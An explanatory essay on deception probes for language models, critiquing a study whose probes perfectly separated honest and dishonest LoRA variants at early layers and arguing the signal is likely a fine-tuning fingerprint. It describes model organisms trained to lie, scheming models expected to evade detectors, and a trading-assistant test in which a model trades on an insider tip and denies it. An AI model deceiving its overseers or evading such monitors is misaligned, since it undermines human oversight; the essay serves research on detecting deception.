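# Why a deception probe that works in the earliest layers should raise suspicion

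## What a deception probe measures

A deception probe is a small statistical classifier that reads a language model's internal activity and scores whether the model is deceiving someone. AI safety researchers want such a tool because a model's text may not show that it is being deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, relay the common argument that a capable enough scheming model would behave almost exactly like an honest one, so only its internals could reveal the deception. The meaning of a probe's score depends heavily on the examples used to build the probe.

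### Layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first looks up each token in a table to get a list of numbers, called the embedding. This is layer 0, where the list for "bank" is the same whether the sentence is about money or rivers. The model then processes the list in a series of steps, called layers. The seven models in Jayabahu's *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) have between 28 and 64 layers.

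Each layer computes a new list of the same length and adds it to the list it received. One part of the layer, called attention, brings in information from other tokens, and a second part (the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP) transforms each token's list separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the result as a running sum. For one token after two layers it comes to

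h₂ = h₀ + (what layer 1 added) + (what layer 2 added)

where h₀ is the embedding. The list h at a given layer is the model's activation at that layer. In GPT-3, a large model from 2020, it holds 12,288 numbers for every token. Because layers add to the sum and do not replace it, information from the embedding can survive a long way up, and an activation at layer 2 is still the embedding plus only two layers' worth of work.

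### The probe and its score

A linear probe takes one activation h and computes

score = w·h + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, b. For a toy activation h = (3, 1), with w = (0.5, −1) and b = 0.2, the score is 1.5 − 1 + 0.2 = 0.7. A high score counts towards "deceptive" and a low one towards "honest".

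A text has many tokens, and each has its own activation at every layer, so researchers must choose which activations to give the probe. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, averages them over the whole text. Jayabahu uses the activation at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers.

Finding good values for w and b requires activations from texts that someone has already sorted into two groups. The language model itself stays frozen. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Falsehoods get the label y = +1, the other texts get y = −1, and the penalty for a single example is log(1 + e^(−y × score)). A falsehood with a score of +3 has a penalty of about 0.05, and one with a score of −3 has a penalty of about 3.05. Training adjusts w and b to minimize the average penalty.

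Training finds whatever difference best separates the two groups of examples, whether or not that difference is deception. The probe gets its name from the labels a person gave those groups. Barez and colleagues give an example from linguistics, where a probe for parts of speech may be detecting word frequency, because the two are correlated. Word frequency is then a confound, meaning something that varies with the label and could explain the probe's success. High accuracy shows that an outside observer can predict the label from the activations, but not that the model uses that information.

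Researchers usually report a probe's success as its AUC ("area under the curve", also written AUROC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive example scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Suppose a probe gives three deceptive texts the scores 2.1, 0.9 and 0.3, and two honest texts the scores 0.5 and −1.2. There are six pairs of one deceptive and one honest text. The deceptive text has the higher score in every pair except 0.3 and 0.5, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

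Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. An AUC far below 0.5 means that the probe ranks the examples backwards, which also requires information about the labels. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If the score of 0.3 in the example rose to 0.51, the AUC would jump to 1.0, although the gap between the two groups would be tiny. Jayabahu cautions that a measured AUC of 1.000 describes the examples in the test and does not guarantee the same result on new ones. An AUC of 1.000 on the training examples would mean even less, because a probe with thousands of weights can fit nearly any labelling of a few hundred texts. Researchers therefore compute the AUC on texts that they kept out of training.

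### Fine-tuning and model organisms

The model's weights, which are separate from the probe's, are the numbers that determine what each layer adds to the sum. Developers set the model's weights in a long first round of training on general text. Fine-tuning is a further, much shorter round on a particular dataset, such as a set of questions with the answers the model should give. The model before fine-tuning is the base model, and a copy fine-tuned on one particular dataset is a variant.

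Ordinary fine-tuning changes all the weights, which takes a lot of computing resources for a large model and requires storing a complete new copy. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed keeping the original weights fixed and training a small set of new weights, called the LoRA adapter, whose output is added to that of the original weights. For GPT-3, the adapter could be as small as 35 megabytes, against 350 gigabytes for the full model. One base model can then serve many purposes with different adapters, and two LoRA variants of it differ only in their adapters.

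Cheap fine-tuning makes it practical to produce a badly behaved model on purpose. Researchers call such a model a model organism, a term from biology. Hubinger (2024), in *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, compares the approach to creating a disease in laboratory mice in order to study it. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a research agenda from the AI company Anthropic, makes the case for doing this with deception. Models that deceive well will evade the available detectors, so nobody will be able to tell which models they are. If researchers build a model to deceive, they already know it is deceptive and can check whether a detection method finds the deception.

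How well known that answer really is has become a matter of dispute, because "deceptive" covers quite different things.

### Wrong, trained to be wrong, and deceptive

The simplest case is a false statement made by mistake. A model whose training data end before an election may name the wrong winner, and there is no reason to expect any internal sign of dishonesty when it does.

Zolfaghari uses the term "synthetic dishonesty" for wrong answers that a model gives because it was trained on wrong answers. The term doesn't imply that the model knows the right answer. For example, Smith and colleagues discuss a model fine-tuned to answer incorrectly whenever the user's name is Alice. They think such a model is probably carrying out a trained response, much as an opossum plays dead, without trying to make Alice believe anything in particular.

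Strategic deception requires more. Smith and colleagues define it as a systematic attempt to make someone believe something false in order to bring about some outcome. A poker bluff qualifies because the player bets high to make the opponent believe the hand is strong, and would play differently if the opponent would draw a different conclusion. The closest example in language models is a well-known test scenario in which a model plays a stock-trading assistant. It receives an inside tip, may trade on it against company policy, and then has to report to its boss. A model that trades on the tip and denies having had it looks strategically deceptive, but Smith and colleagues hesitate to call it that, because the prompt casts the model as a character in a story and it may just be playing the part.

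We have no obvious reason to expect a trained reflex and a calculated lie to look alike inside a model, so a probe that detects one could miss the other entirely.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) counts a statement as a lie only if the model believes it to be false. By this definition, a model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It might instead have come to believe the new claim, or have learned only to associate a question with an answer. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

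One of their own model organisms provides better evidence. It was trained to treat the user as a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. When the user asks for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, the model uses the feminine forms, and its written reasoning cites the user's gender as the reason. When asked directly, it says it doesn't have that information. The belief therefore shows up in behaviour other than the denial, whereas a model trained only on wrong answers to quiz questions provides no comparable evidence.

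### Two ways to get labelled examples

Researchers have two main ways to fill the two piles that a probe needs.

In the one-model design, a single model runs under two conditions. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses a version from earlier work on deception probes. One prompt is "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world." The other replaces "an honest person" with "a deceptive person". After either prompt, the researchers insert the same statement as the model's reply, for example one that begins "The blue whale is the". They drop the last five tokens so that the probe's input doesn't include the part that makes the statement true or false. The probe then uses the remaining activations to predict which prompt preceded the statement.

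Other one-model studies label replies that the model writes itself. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and got a statement wrong that it otherwise gets right. The second condition excludes mistakes due to ignorance.

This design has its own confound. The instruction differs between the piles, so a probe might respond to the request for deception, or to the role-play, more than to any intent to deceive. But the weights are identical throughout, so the probe can't rely on differences between models.

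The two-variant design gives up that protection. Zolfaghari took five base models with 1.4 to 9 billion weights and made two LoRA variants of each, one trained on correct question-and-answer pairs and the other on plausible but incorrect ones. Model by model, the size of the dataset and the training settings were the same for both variants. A logistic-regression probe, which is a linear probe of the kind described above, then had to tell the "honest" activations from the "dishonest" ones. The attraction is that no prompt has to ask for dishonesty, because the behaviour comes from training. The labels come free as well, since each activation takes the label of the variant that produced it. With a few invented questions, the data look like this:

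| Question and answer | Variant that processed the text | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia? Canberra. | trained on correct answers | honest |
| Capital of Australia? Sydney. | trained on wrong answers | dishonest |
| Largest planet? Jupiter. | trained on correct answers | honest |
| Largest planet? Saturn. | trained on wrong answers | dishonest |

The label in the last column always matches the model variant in the middle column, so either can be worked out from the other. Keeping some questions out of training does not separate the two, because those questions also go through one variant or the other, and their labels still match the variant.

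The answers in the first column also differ between the piles, which explains part of what a probe can detect. When Zolfaghari applied the same procedure to the base models, before any fine-tuning, the best AUC for each model was between 0.72 and 0.84. Each test involved only one model, so this separation must come from the texts. Any increase in AUC above that level comes from the fine-tuning, and could reflect a difference in honesty or only a difference between two sets of weights.

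Jayabahu calls this complete overlap between two labels "perfect aliasing" and uses a small game to show how far it can mislead. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and flip for a rival. With allies, the true bit and the answer called for are always equal. A probe trained only on conversations with allies to read the true bit therefore gets the same training data as a probe for the answer called for, and ends up with the same w and b.

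They come apart only with rivals. In a version of the model Gemma-2-9B that had learned the game through rewards and deceived rivals every time, the supposed truth probe had an AUC of 0.006 at the final layer, an almost perfectly reversed ranking. It would be easy to conclude that the model had hidden the truth or lost it. Yet when Jayabahu trained a probe on allies and rivals together, it read the true bit from the same activations with an AUC of 1.000. (That probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the separation of the two labels may not account for the whole gain.)

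In the two-variant design, the dishonest examples are exactly those from the second variant, both in training and in testing on new questions. Zolfaghari's probes told the variants apart almost without error, in most models within the first few layers. This accuracy doesn't show whether the probes detected dishonesty or some other difference between the variants.

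## A probe that scored perfectly in the first layers

Zolfaghari first published these results in May 2026, presenting the probes as detectors of dishonesty that could monitor a model from its earliest layers. The revised version, which has a new title, keeps the near-perfect scores but drops much of that interpretation.

### How the study worked

The questions came from *TruthfulQA* (2021), a benchmark of 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. It targets questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. One is "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?" Nothing in particular happens, but many people believe it causes arthritis. The benchmark supplies both true answers and plausible false ones, which makes it convenient for training a model to answer wrongly.

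The experiment used an honest and a dishonest variant of each of five base models: Pythia-1.4B, Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The number before the "B" is the approximate number of weights in billions. For Gemma-2-2B, Zolfaghari repeated the experiment with three random seeds, which are starting numbers for the random choices made in training.

Each layer's probe received only the average of a text's activations across its tokens at that layer. If fine-tuning adds the same small shift to every token's activation, the average keeps the whole shift, while much of the variation between tokens cancels out. In a text of twenty tokens, a difference in just one token, such as a wrong date, shrinks to a twentieth of its size.

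Zolfaghari then trained a separate logistic regression at each layer to tell the two variants' averages apart, and tested these probes with five-fold cross-validation. The texts were split into five parts, and each part was used to test probes trained on the other four. More flexible, nonlinear probes did no better than the linear ones.

The first version gave these results:

| Base model | Layer with the best AUC | Best AUC, honest against dishonest variant | Best AUC, same procedure on the base model |
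|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 of 32 | 1.000 | 0.805 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 of 28 | 1.000 | 0.838 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 of 26 | 1.000 | 0.729 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3 of 42 | 1.000 | 0.818 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 11 of 24 | about 0.705 | 0.705 |

In Llama, the probe ranked the examples perfectly after a single processing step beyond the embedding. An AUC can't rise above 1.000, so for the first four models the table shows only where the ranking first became perfect. The gap between the groups kept growing. In Llama, the distance between the average honest and average dishonest activations was largest at layer 32, the last layer.

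The three runs of Gemma-2-2B gave nearly the same results, so a lucky random start probably doesn't explain them. Repeating the run doesn't remove the confound between label and variant, though.

### The first interpretation

Zolfaghari concluded that training on wrong answers creates a "domain-invariant" representation of dishonesty, meaning one that does not depend on the subject of the question. As evidence, Zolfaghari computed the direction that separates the two variants' activations on TruthfulQA, and did the same on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects. A cosine similarity of 1 means that two directions are the same, and 0 means that they are at right angles. In every model except Pythia, the similarity between the TruthfulQA and MMLU directions, averaged over the layers, was between 0.80 and 0.92.

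The practical recommendation was to monitor models at layers 1 to 4. A monitor that reads layer 1 of a 32-layer model can run before the other 31 layers, so it would be fast and use little compute.

Zolfaghari picked these layers for their calibration, or how closely a probe's probabilities match the actual frequencies. If a well-calibrated probe gives each of a hundred texts an 80% probability of being dishonest, about eighty of them are dishonest. In each of four models, the best layer was between 1 and 4 and had an average calibration error below 0.01. Pythia's best layer was 11, with an error of 0.303, although Zolfaghari wrote that the range of 1 to 4 held for all the models.

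Calibration adds little information once a probe separates the groups perfectly. A probe that gives every dishonest text a probability of 99.9% and every honest one 0.1% has a calibration error of just 0.001. It would have the same error if it were only detecting which variant produced the activation.

Zolfaghari also tested the probes with random noise added only to the dishonest activations. At the highest noise level, a standard deviation of 2, the AUC in Llama was 0.610 in early layers and 1.000 in late ones. Zolfaghari took the late layers' resistance to noise as a sign that the model gradually consolidates its representation of dishonesty.

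A simpler explanation is that the gap between the two groups was large compared with the noise. Noise of this kind typically moves an activation by about 2 along any one direction, and the two groups in Llama were 27.6 apart at the last layer. If the noise was equally large at every layer, it was unlikely to mix up the groups at the last one, whatever the gap represented. The gap could also have grown without consolidation, because each layer adds its output to a running sum, so differences between two sets of weights can accumulate from layer to layer.

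Zolfaghari anticipated the objection that fine-tuning might have made the groups trivially easy to separate, and offered two defences. Probes on the unmodified base models scored much lower, between 0.705 and 0.838, so fine-tuning must have changed the activations. Probes trained on TruthfulQA also worked on MMLU with almost no loss in four of the models, which Zolfaghari would not expect from a quirk of one dataset. In the first version, Zolfaghari also limited the claims to synthetic dishonesty and left open whether a strategically deceptive model would show the same pattern.

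### What differed between the two groups

The base-model scores show that the two groups contained different texts, and the embeddings also suggest this. In Pythia, the average activations of the two groups were already 0.019 apart at layer 0. Layer 0 activations come straight from the embedding lookup table, which LoRA adapters normally don't change, so two groups of identical texts would have had a distance of zero.

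Most likely, the honest variant processed correct answers and the dishonest variant processed wrong ones. This is an inference from the scores, and Zolfaghari's published code would be the place to check it. The variants might, for instance, have written the answers themselves. In either case the label, the variant and the text all varied together. If the inference is right, the study filled only two of the four possible cells:

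| | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Variant trained on correct answers** | label "honest" | no examples |
| **Variant trained on wrong answers** | no examples | label "dishonest" |

Examples in the empty cells would distinguish between the different explanations. If the variant trained on correct answers were given wrong ones, a probe that had learned to recognize wrong answers would label these examples dishonest, while one that had learned to recognize the variant would label them honest. In the two cells that the study filled, both probes would assign the same labels.

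The texts themselves contain clues that have little to do with truth. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a logistic regression on six simple features of TruthfulQA's answers:

- the number of negations
- whether the answer opens with a negation
- how much it hedges
- the number of words
- the average length of a word
- how varied the vocabulary is

Their classifier used no language model and never saw the questions, but it still reached an AUC of 0.715 on 790 pairs of true and false answers.

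Negation was the most useful clue. When Namjoo and colleagues left out the number of negations, the AUC fell to 0.641. The project's web page, *judging by the cover*, reports that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, against 6% of the false ones. This is natural in a benchmark about misconceptions, where the right answer is often "no", but it lets a classifier identify many of the true answers just by looking for a negation.

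In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), a logistic regression reached a similar score of 0.731 on TruthfulQA by exploiting the style of the answers. The true answers tend to be longer and more cautious than the false ones.

These scores are very close to those of two of Zolfaghari's base models, 0.705 for Pythia and 0.729 for Gemma-2-2B. The comparison is rough, since the classifiers had different inputs and perhaps somewhat different sets of answers. But it shows that a probe can reach about 0.7 on this benchmark with no information about which answers are true. The three larger base models scored above 0.8, so their activations probably contained more information that the probe could use, which could be knowledge of the facts or just subtler features of the wording.

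### The revision

The revised title, *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, mentions neither dishonesty nor deception. The question in the revised abstract is whether training on incorrect responses leaves a "linearly recoverable trace" in the activations. The answer is still yes, and in four of the five models the probes reach an AUC of at least 0.9997 within the first few layers.

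New experiments made Zolfaghari more cautious about that trace. A control experiment showed that LoRA fine-tuning leaves a strong fingerprint on the activations whatever the training data contain. The direction the probes had found worked poorly on reworded questions, and steering the models along it gave no reliable evidence that it affects what they write. The first version had listed the lack of such interventions as a limitation, which the revision partly addresses.

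Zolfaghari still describes a signal related to honesty in the revised abstract, and calls the fingerprint largely separable from it. But the abstract doesn't recommend monitoring models at layers 1 to 4, and it stresses the limits on what the results mean.

### The Pythia anomaly

In the first version, the best AUC for Pythia's two variants was about 0.705, the same as for the Pythia base model. In the revision, the variants' best AUC is 0.9997.

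In the first version, Zolfaghari suggested that Pythia's AUC on TruthfulQA was low because 1.4 billion weights might be too few for the model to form a general representation of dishonesty. Size can't explain the low AUC, however, because the model in the revision is just as small. The revised abstract doesn't mention the change. Pythia's base-model score seems to have changed too, since the lowest such score in the revision is about 0.72. That suggests a new run of the experiment, not just a corrected typo.

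One possibility is that Pythia's adapters had no effect in the first set of tests. The way LoRA works makes this easy to picture. An adapter for one grid of weights in the model consists of two smaller grids, A and B. As *AILoRA* (2025) describes, the model then uses the weights

W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA

where W₀ is the original grid, r is a number that sets the adapter's size, and α is a scaling factor. Training normally starts with random numbers in A and only zeros in B. The product BA is then zero, so the model with the adapter is identical to the base model. *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* (2024) explains why A can't start at zero as well: with zeros in both grids, the adapter would never learn anything.

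In a toy adapter where A is the row (2, 3) and B is a column of two zeros, every number in BA is 0. If training changes the first number in B to 0.1, the top row of BA becomes (0.2, 0.3), and the model's behaviour can change. If training doesn't change B, or if the test script never loads the adapter, the variant is still an exact copy of the base model.

In that case, honest Pythia and dishonest Pythia would have been the same model. The probe would have received the same activations as in the base-model test, so its AUC would also have been the same. That matches the two scores of 0.705.

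The other Pythia results also fit this explanation. With identical weights, the probe could have used only the texts, and clues such as an opening "no" would probably not help with exam questions. The AUC on MMLU was 0.522, barely above guessing. The directions from TruthfulQA and MMLU should also have had little in common, and their average cosine similarity was −0.087.

None of this is conclusive. Poor transfer is weak evidence of a broken adapter, because in the revision, where Pythia's adapters clearly have an effect, the probe still transfers to MMLU much worse than it does in the other models. The matching scores are stronger evidence, but the first version gives only an approximate score for the variants, and somebody may have copied the base-model score into the wrong column.

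A direct test would run the same text through both original Pythia variants and subtract one set of activations from the other. If the adapters had no effect, the difference would be zero at every layer.

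## What the early layers of a language model can compute

In four of the five models that Zolfaghari tested, the probe first reached a perfect score at layer 1, 2 or 3. That is suspicious in itself, because a language model has done very little processing by then. The argument from depth has three steps:

1. The earliest layers mostly hold the identity of each word and a little of its local context.
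2. Telling that an answer is false, or an attempt to mislead, requires recalling a fact and comparing it with the answer, which happens in later layers.
3. A perfect score at layer 1 therefore probably comes from something other than falsehood or deception.

### What the first layers hold

The first premise follows partly from the fact that each layer adds its output to the activation it receives. An activation at layer 1 is the embedding plus the output of a single layer, so most of what it contains is still the word itself. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "Bridge" in "Golden Gate Bridge". The word's embedding is the same as in any other mention of a bridge. Attention has to bring in "Golden" and "Gate" before an MLP can respond to the whole name and add an associated fact, such as that the bridge is in San Francisco.

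*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) turned each layer's activation into a guess at the next token, to show what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the guesses at the first layer were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with 33% of the model's final predictions. The paper's explanation is that the first layers have gathered little context and can't yet draw on stored facts, so a common token is the best guess. But this method may underestimate the early layers, because a trained probe can find information that the model's own output step doesn't pick up.

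### Where models recall facts

To recognize "Capital of Australia? Sydney." as false, a model has to combine the words of the question, recall Canberra and compare it with Sydney. Recognizing an attempt to mislead takes even more computation, because a false answer can also be an honest mistake.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied which layers Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B need for this kind of recall. One of their prompts is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model should continue with "German". They froze the activations of the name at one layer by copying them into all the layers above, and looked for the earliest layer where they could do this and still get the right answer, which was layer 9 in their illustration. They then replaced the name's activations at some of the lower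 layers with those from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it did not need those layers.

For most facts, the necessary processing took more than one layer and ended in the early-to-middle part of the model. A second, deeper set of layers could usually do the same processing. This supports the second premise but also limits it, because recall can be complete well before the middle of the model.

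The recalled fact then has to reach the position where the model uses it. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found two important sites in all the language models it tested: the early layers at the tokens of the name, and the middle-to-late layers at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

Recall may start earlier in some model families than in others. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) added noise to the name in a prompt so that the model lost the fact, then restored one part of the model's activity at a time to see which parts recovered the answer. In GPT-2-XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, the MLPs in early layers mattered most. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, early attention mattered most, especially in the fourth of 28 layers. That is close to layer 2, where Zolfaghari's probe became perfect in the larger Qwen2.5-7B. The argument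 from depth is therefore weaker for Qwen than for Llama, where one layer was enough.

### Thirty-two layers against one

Zolfaghari's own results make the argument much stronger. Before fine-tuning, no layer of any base model gave a probe an AUC above 0.838, even where the model has had time to recall facts and compare them with the answer. After fine-tuning, a probe on layer 1 of Llama reached 1.000.

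If the probe detected false answers in both cases, a single layer of the fine-tuned Llama would separate false answers from true ones better than any of the 32 layers of the original. It is hard to see how fine-tuning would have added that ability. It consisted of two or three passes through a set of question-and-answer pairs, and each variant was trained on only right answers or only wrong ones, so neither had to tell them apart.

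In the first version, Zolfaghari used this gap to argue that the separation was meaningful. But a fine-tuning fingerprint, a difference in activations that reveals which variant produced them regardless of the text, would also cause the gap. Only the two-variant test has such a fingerprint, because the base-model test uses a single set of weights.

The gap could therefore reflect either a fingerprint or a concept of dishonesty. The revision also shows that a fingerprint alone would be enough to explain it, since a probe distinguished two adapters trained on data unrelated to honesty, with an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00 starting at layer 1.

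### Depth profiles within a single model

Taking all the examples from one model rules out such a fingerprint, because the weights are the same throughout. In two 2025 studies that did this, the probes performed best in much later layers.

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) asked models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights to write a short, persuasive argument for one of two answers to an exam question. The argument counted as deceptive if the assigned answer was wrong. The instructions had the same wording in both cases, so the prompt didn't contain a word like "deceptive" that would reveal the label.

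The probes were right about 50% of the time in the early layers, no better than guessing. Accuracy peaked about two-thirds of the way through the model and then declined slightly. The peak was below 70% for the models with fewer than 3 billion weights, and about 90% for a 7-billion-weight model trained to reason. This fits the idea that the probe depends on the model knowing the right answer, since larger models know more. But Boxo and colleagues point out that larger models also have longer activation vectors, which give a probe more numbers to use.

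Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, used instruction-tuned versions of two models from Zolfaghari's study. They gave the models statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan." and asked for a verdict of "True" or "False". They told the models to answer correctly in one prompt, to answer incorrectly in another, and just to answer in a neutral third. They then used separate probes for each prompt to predict the verdict that the instructions called for.

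| Model | Best layer for predicting the verdict (Long and colleagues) | First perfect layer for telling two variants apart (Zolfaghari) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 14 of 32 | 1 of 32 |
| Gemma-2-9B | about 21 of 42 | 3 of 42 |

Under any one of the prompts, the verdict depends only on whether the statement is true, so these probes measure truth, or the answer the model is about to give, rather than deception itself. They are still a useful comparison because a probe that detects wrong answers must also use information about truth.

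Long and colleagues also broke the activations down into simpler components and compared these directly between the honest and dishonest prompts. In Llama, the two conditions diverged most sharply between layers 10 and 16, well after the first few layers, even though the prompts themselves contained obviously different words, such as "honest" and "dishonest".

### Which tokens the probe reads

The comparison isn't entirely fair, however, because Boxo and colleagues and Long and colleagues used the activation at the final token, whereas Zolfaghari averaged activations over the whole text. In the first layers, the final token's activation contains only the information about earlier words that one or two rounds of attention have moved there, while an average includes every word's embedding from the start. Some of the difference in depth could therefore come from the choice of tokens.

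The choice of which tokens a probe reads can change the result considerably. Boxo and colleagues tried combining several tokens and got worse results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a direction in the activations could separate test questions from ordinary use. For one model, Nemotron3-49B, the last token separated the two groups well, but at an unusual depth. The average over tokens separated them from the middle layers onward, but with an AUC of about 0.3, which means the ranking was backwards.

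Averaging alone can't explain a perfect score at layer 1, because Zolfaghari used it for the base models too, and they reached 0.838 at most. But averaging does make a fingerprint much easier to detect.

A rough calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that an activation holds 4,096 numbers, that each of them varies between tokens with a standard deviation of 1, and that the two variants differ by only 0.02 in every number. Suppose also that all this variation is independent and follows a bell curve. The best possible linear probe on a single token then separates the groups by

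d = √4096 × 0.02 / 1 = 1.28 standard deviations

The corresponding AUC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. This comes to about 0.82. Averaging over 25 tokens leaves the difference of 0.02 as it is but reduces the standard deviation to 1/√25 = 0.2, so that

d = √4096 × 0.02 / 0.2 = 6.4 standard deviations

and the AUC is above 0.9999. The numbers in a real activation are not independent, so the exact figures mean little. But a shift that would be minor at one token can become an almost perfect signal in the average.

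### Cues in the words

Early layers represent the words in a text, and words can be legitimate evidence of deception. A person who reads "trust me, this is completely safe" may become suspicious before checking any facts. An above-chance score in an early layer therefore doesn't prove that the probe is faulty.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports a probe that predicted which prompts would lead a single model with 70 billion weights to give a type of response called "derail". Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5, and the probe's accuracy rose from 0.63 at layer 0 to 0.87 in the later layers. The same kind of probe reached 0.72 using only a much smaller model's activations on the prompts, though that model had never written those responses. The prompts that led to derailing were more ambiguous, and the small model's activations reflected that ambiguity too.

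In Zolfaghari's study, the base-model probes could use the same kind of cues and still scored well below 1.000, so the wording alone probably doesn't explain the perfect scores.

A probe can sometimes separate two kinds of text perfectly by their words alone. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, gave Chameleon-7B, a model trained on text and images, 250 navigation problems and 250 logic problems. A probe distinguished the two tasks with 100% accuracy in each of the model's 32 layers. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to vocabulary, since the navigation problems use words like "left" and "forward" and the logic problems use words like "True" and "and". In another model, Qwen3-VL-8B, even randomly chosen directions in its activations distinguished the tasks with an average accuracy of 82.5%.

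A probe score of 1.000 at every layer doesn't show where in the model the spatial reasoning takes place. Zhang and colleagues got a more informative measurement by using only the navigation problems and predicting whether the route ended ahead of the starting point or behind it. The probe could not succeed at this just by recognizing the task. At layer 5 of Chameleon-7B, its accuracy was 84.2%, compared with 67% for always choosing the more common answer.

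### Layer 0 as a check

Layer 0 can show how much of a probe's success comes from the texts. Zolfaghari's adapters change the attention and MLP parts of the model but not the embedding table. If both variants process the same text, their activations at layer 0 are identical, number for number. Every "honest" example then has a "dishonest" twin with the same score, so the AUC is exactly 0.5 for any probe. (This assumes that both copies of a text are always in the same part of the data. If one copy is used for training and the other for testing, the probe learns the wrong label for the test example and may score below 0.5.)

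The adapters first affect the activations at layer 1. What a perfect score there means depends on how the researchers built the two groups:

| What differs between the groups | AUC at layer 0 | Source of a perfect AUC at layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the texts | above 0.5 if the words give clues | the texts |
| Only the variants | 0.5 | the adapters |
| Texts and variants | above 0.5 if the words give clues | the texts, the adapters or both |

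Zolfaghari's main experiment belongs in the last row because the groups already differ at layer 0. Running every answer through both model variants would rule out the texts as an explanation and move the experiment to the middle row. This check doesn't work if fine-tuning changes the embedding table, because the variants would differ at layer 0 even on identical text.

An implausibly good result at layer 0 can also indicate a problem with the measurement. Zhang and colleagues applied their navigation probes to the last token of the prompt and report that in eight of ten models, the embedding layer best predicted whether the route ended ahead or behind. But the embedding of a single token contains no information about the earlier instructions. Their layer 0 may already include some processing, or the last token may have varied with the answer.

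### What fine-tuning could add to an early layer

The argument from depth relies on what early layers normally do, and fine-tuning might change that. An adapter in the first layer is unlikely to enable that layer to check facts, but it could add something simpler. For example, the dishonest variant might add the same signal to every text at layer 1, which later layers might then use to produce a wrong answer.

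Such a signal would require no recall of facts, so the argument from depth doesn't rule it out. It would also be a real part of the dishonest behaviour, because the variant would answer differently without it. But it would be present even when the variant processed a correct answer, so a monitor based on it would flag everything from that variant and couldn't pick out the false statements. A probe's score can't distinguish this signal from a fingerprint that has no effect on the answers, because the score doesn't measure whether later layers use what the probe detects.

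### Why a late peak is not enough

Layers add to the activation without erasing it, so a mark from layer 1 can still be present at layer 20, and the adapters in between can add more. A probe in the middle of the model can therefore pick up these marks too, even though factual recall is further along there.

A confound can produce high probe accuracy in late layers even when there is no early signal. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Qwen3-14B represents deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning differently (abductive reasoning looks for the best explanation of some observations). The probe's accuracy was near chance in the early layers and reached 100% at layer 32 of 40, as one might expect for an abstract concept. However, the problems for each type of reasoning came from a different benchmark, so the probe could succeed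 by recognizing the benchmark.

Sahoo and colleagues removed the part of the activations that they could predict from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length. The probe's accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. They conclude that the probe had detected only the format. That conclusion is too strong because each benchmark corresponded to one type of reasoning, so removing information about the benchmark also removed information about the reasoning. The accuracy would have dropped even if the model did represent types of reasoning. The experiment does show that a perfect score in a late layer isn't enough to tell whether a probe detected the type of reasoning or only the format.

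The late rise may result from where Sahoo and colleagues read the activation, which was at the last token of the input. Their prompts followed a uniform template. If the prompts all ended in the same words, the last token's embedding was the same for all three benchmarks, and information from the rest of the prompt could reach that position only through attention. The depth of the peak would then depend on how that information moves through the model rather than on where the model represents a type of reasoning.

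## How fine-tuning marks a model's activations

A fine-tuned model's activations can differ from the base model's even on texts unrelated to the fine-tuning data. If the difference is nearly the same on every text, a probe can use it to identify the model regardless of the text's content.

### The arithmetic of an adapter

A LoRA adapter adds (α/r)BA to a grid of weights W. If x is the list of numbers entering the grid, the output is therefore

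Wx + (α/r)BAx

The second term is everything the adapter adds at this point. The grid A reduces x to r numbers, where r is typically between 8 and 64, and B expands them back into a full-length list.

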